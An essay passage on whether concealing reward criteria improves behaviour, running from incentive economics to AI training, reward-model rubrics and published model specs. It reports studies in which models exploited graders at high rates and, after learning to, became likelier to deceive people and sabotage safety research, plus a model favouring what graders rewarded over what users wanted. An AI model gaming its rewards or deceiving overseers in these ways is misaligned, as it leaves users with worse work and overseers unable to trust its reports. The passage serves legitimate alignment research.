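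### When hiding a criterion improves people's work

Economists have studied when it helps to keep people uncertain about what will earn a reward. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employer who wants a worker to put balanced effort into two tasks. Some workers find the first task easier and others the second, and only the worker knows which. If the employer announces a fixed rate of pay for each task, workers concentrate on the one they find easier. In this model, no announced scheme with fixed rates gets both types of worker to put effort into both tasks, even if workers can choose between several schemes.

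The employer can instead choose between two pay formulas at random and keep the result secret until the work is done. Suppose one formula pays 3 for each unit of task A and 1 for each unit of task B, and the other reverses these rates. A worker who does ten units of A earns either 30 or 10, while one who does five units of each earns 20 under either formula. Both earn 20 on average, so a worker who dislikes risk will prefer to do some of each task, unless one is much easier.

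Concealment doesn't pay in this model if any of these conditions holds:

- The employer already knows which task the worker finds easier.
- The worker's dislike of risk is too weak to make them do both tasks.
- The employer gains too little from balanced effort.

Keeping the criteria hidden is more likely to benefit the employer if workers only slightly prefer one task over another, strongly dislike risk, and work at tasks where luck has little effect on measured performance. Even then, the employer has to compensate them for the uncertainty.

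Hiding criteria to prevent gaming is an old idea. Ederer and colleagues quote Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't predict which parts the examination would cover. They also cite Bevan and Hood, who in 2004 proposed making the assessment of English health service organizations more random because some were gaming the published indicators. The Kenyan phone experiment also supports concealment, since disclosing the formulas made the scores less accurate.

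This argument is much weaker for a model in training, because the standard update has no built-in penalty for risk. If a developer switches at random between two reward formulas, the average update is roughly the same as from one formula with averaged weights. It is simpler to build the balance into the reward, for example by rewarding only the lower of two scores. Ten units of A and none of B would then earn a reward of 0, while five of each would earn 5. Uncertainty might still influence a model that reasons about its grader, since such a model could prepare for both formulas.

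### What concealment costs

A hidden criterion adds noise for a learner that is trying to do the stated task. Suppose the visible scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, and half the responses also earn a hidden bonus of 0.3 unrelated to their quality. The standard deviation of the total reward is then 0.18, so a response one standard deviation better than average on the stated task has an average advantage of about 0.55, compared with 1 without the bonus. The model therefore learns the stated task more slowly.

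Learners can also be wrong about what is rewarded. The icon players kept choosing an irrelevant feature because it never reduced their reward, and the model rewarded for "Tuesday" also wrote "iron" more often. If the criterion were public, someone could tell the players about their mistake, or notice that "iron" had never earned a reward.

Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes in the criterion. When Sodhi and colleagues turned their reward models' preferences into rubrics, they found that one model valued concrete answers even if these contained minor inaccuracies. Another, which judged web pages, preferred a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons didn't work. Nobody had deliberately hidden these preferences, but developers couldn't correct them without knowing about them. Sodhi and colleagues caution that it is unclear how reliably editing a rubric would improve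 a model trained on it.

### What disclosure adds

Developers now publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also removed much of its detailed style guidance. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models likewise explains why the company wants the behaviour it describes.

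The argument for explaining reasons is that a reason covers more cases than a list of rewarded behaviours. Stating a rule's purpose can also distinguish it from another rule that earns the same reward on every training prompt, which rewards alone can't do. Whether a published document makes such distinctions depends on how it handles difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples several principles already support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when principles conflict.

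What developers say about an exploit during training can also affect what else the model learns from it. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments at Anthropic, Rogero reports, models that learned to exploit their graders also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable worked better. One explanation is that the model was then following instructions, so the rewards didn't reinforce disobedience. Rogero adds that researchers still understand the effect poorly, that it has known gaps, and that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend the method only alongside other safeguards.

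Telling a model that exploits are unwanted may do little once it has learned to use them. Rogero reproduces results from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, for one task with several versions of the prompt. The rate of exploiting was 80% both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the prompt asked for only methods the task's designer likely intended.

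Developers can publish their aims and still keep their test cases private, just as students know the syllabus but not the exam questions. Publishing aims is different from publishing a grader's mistakes. The documents in Marks and colleagues' experiment described behaviour that graders rewarded but users didn't want, and the model learned to favour what the graders rewarded. If the reward contradicts a published aim, the aim may have little effect on such a model, as the late o3 checkpoint's broken promises suggest.
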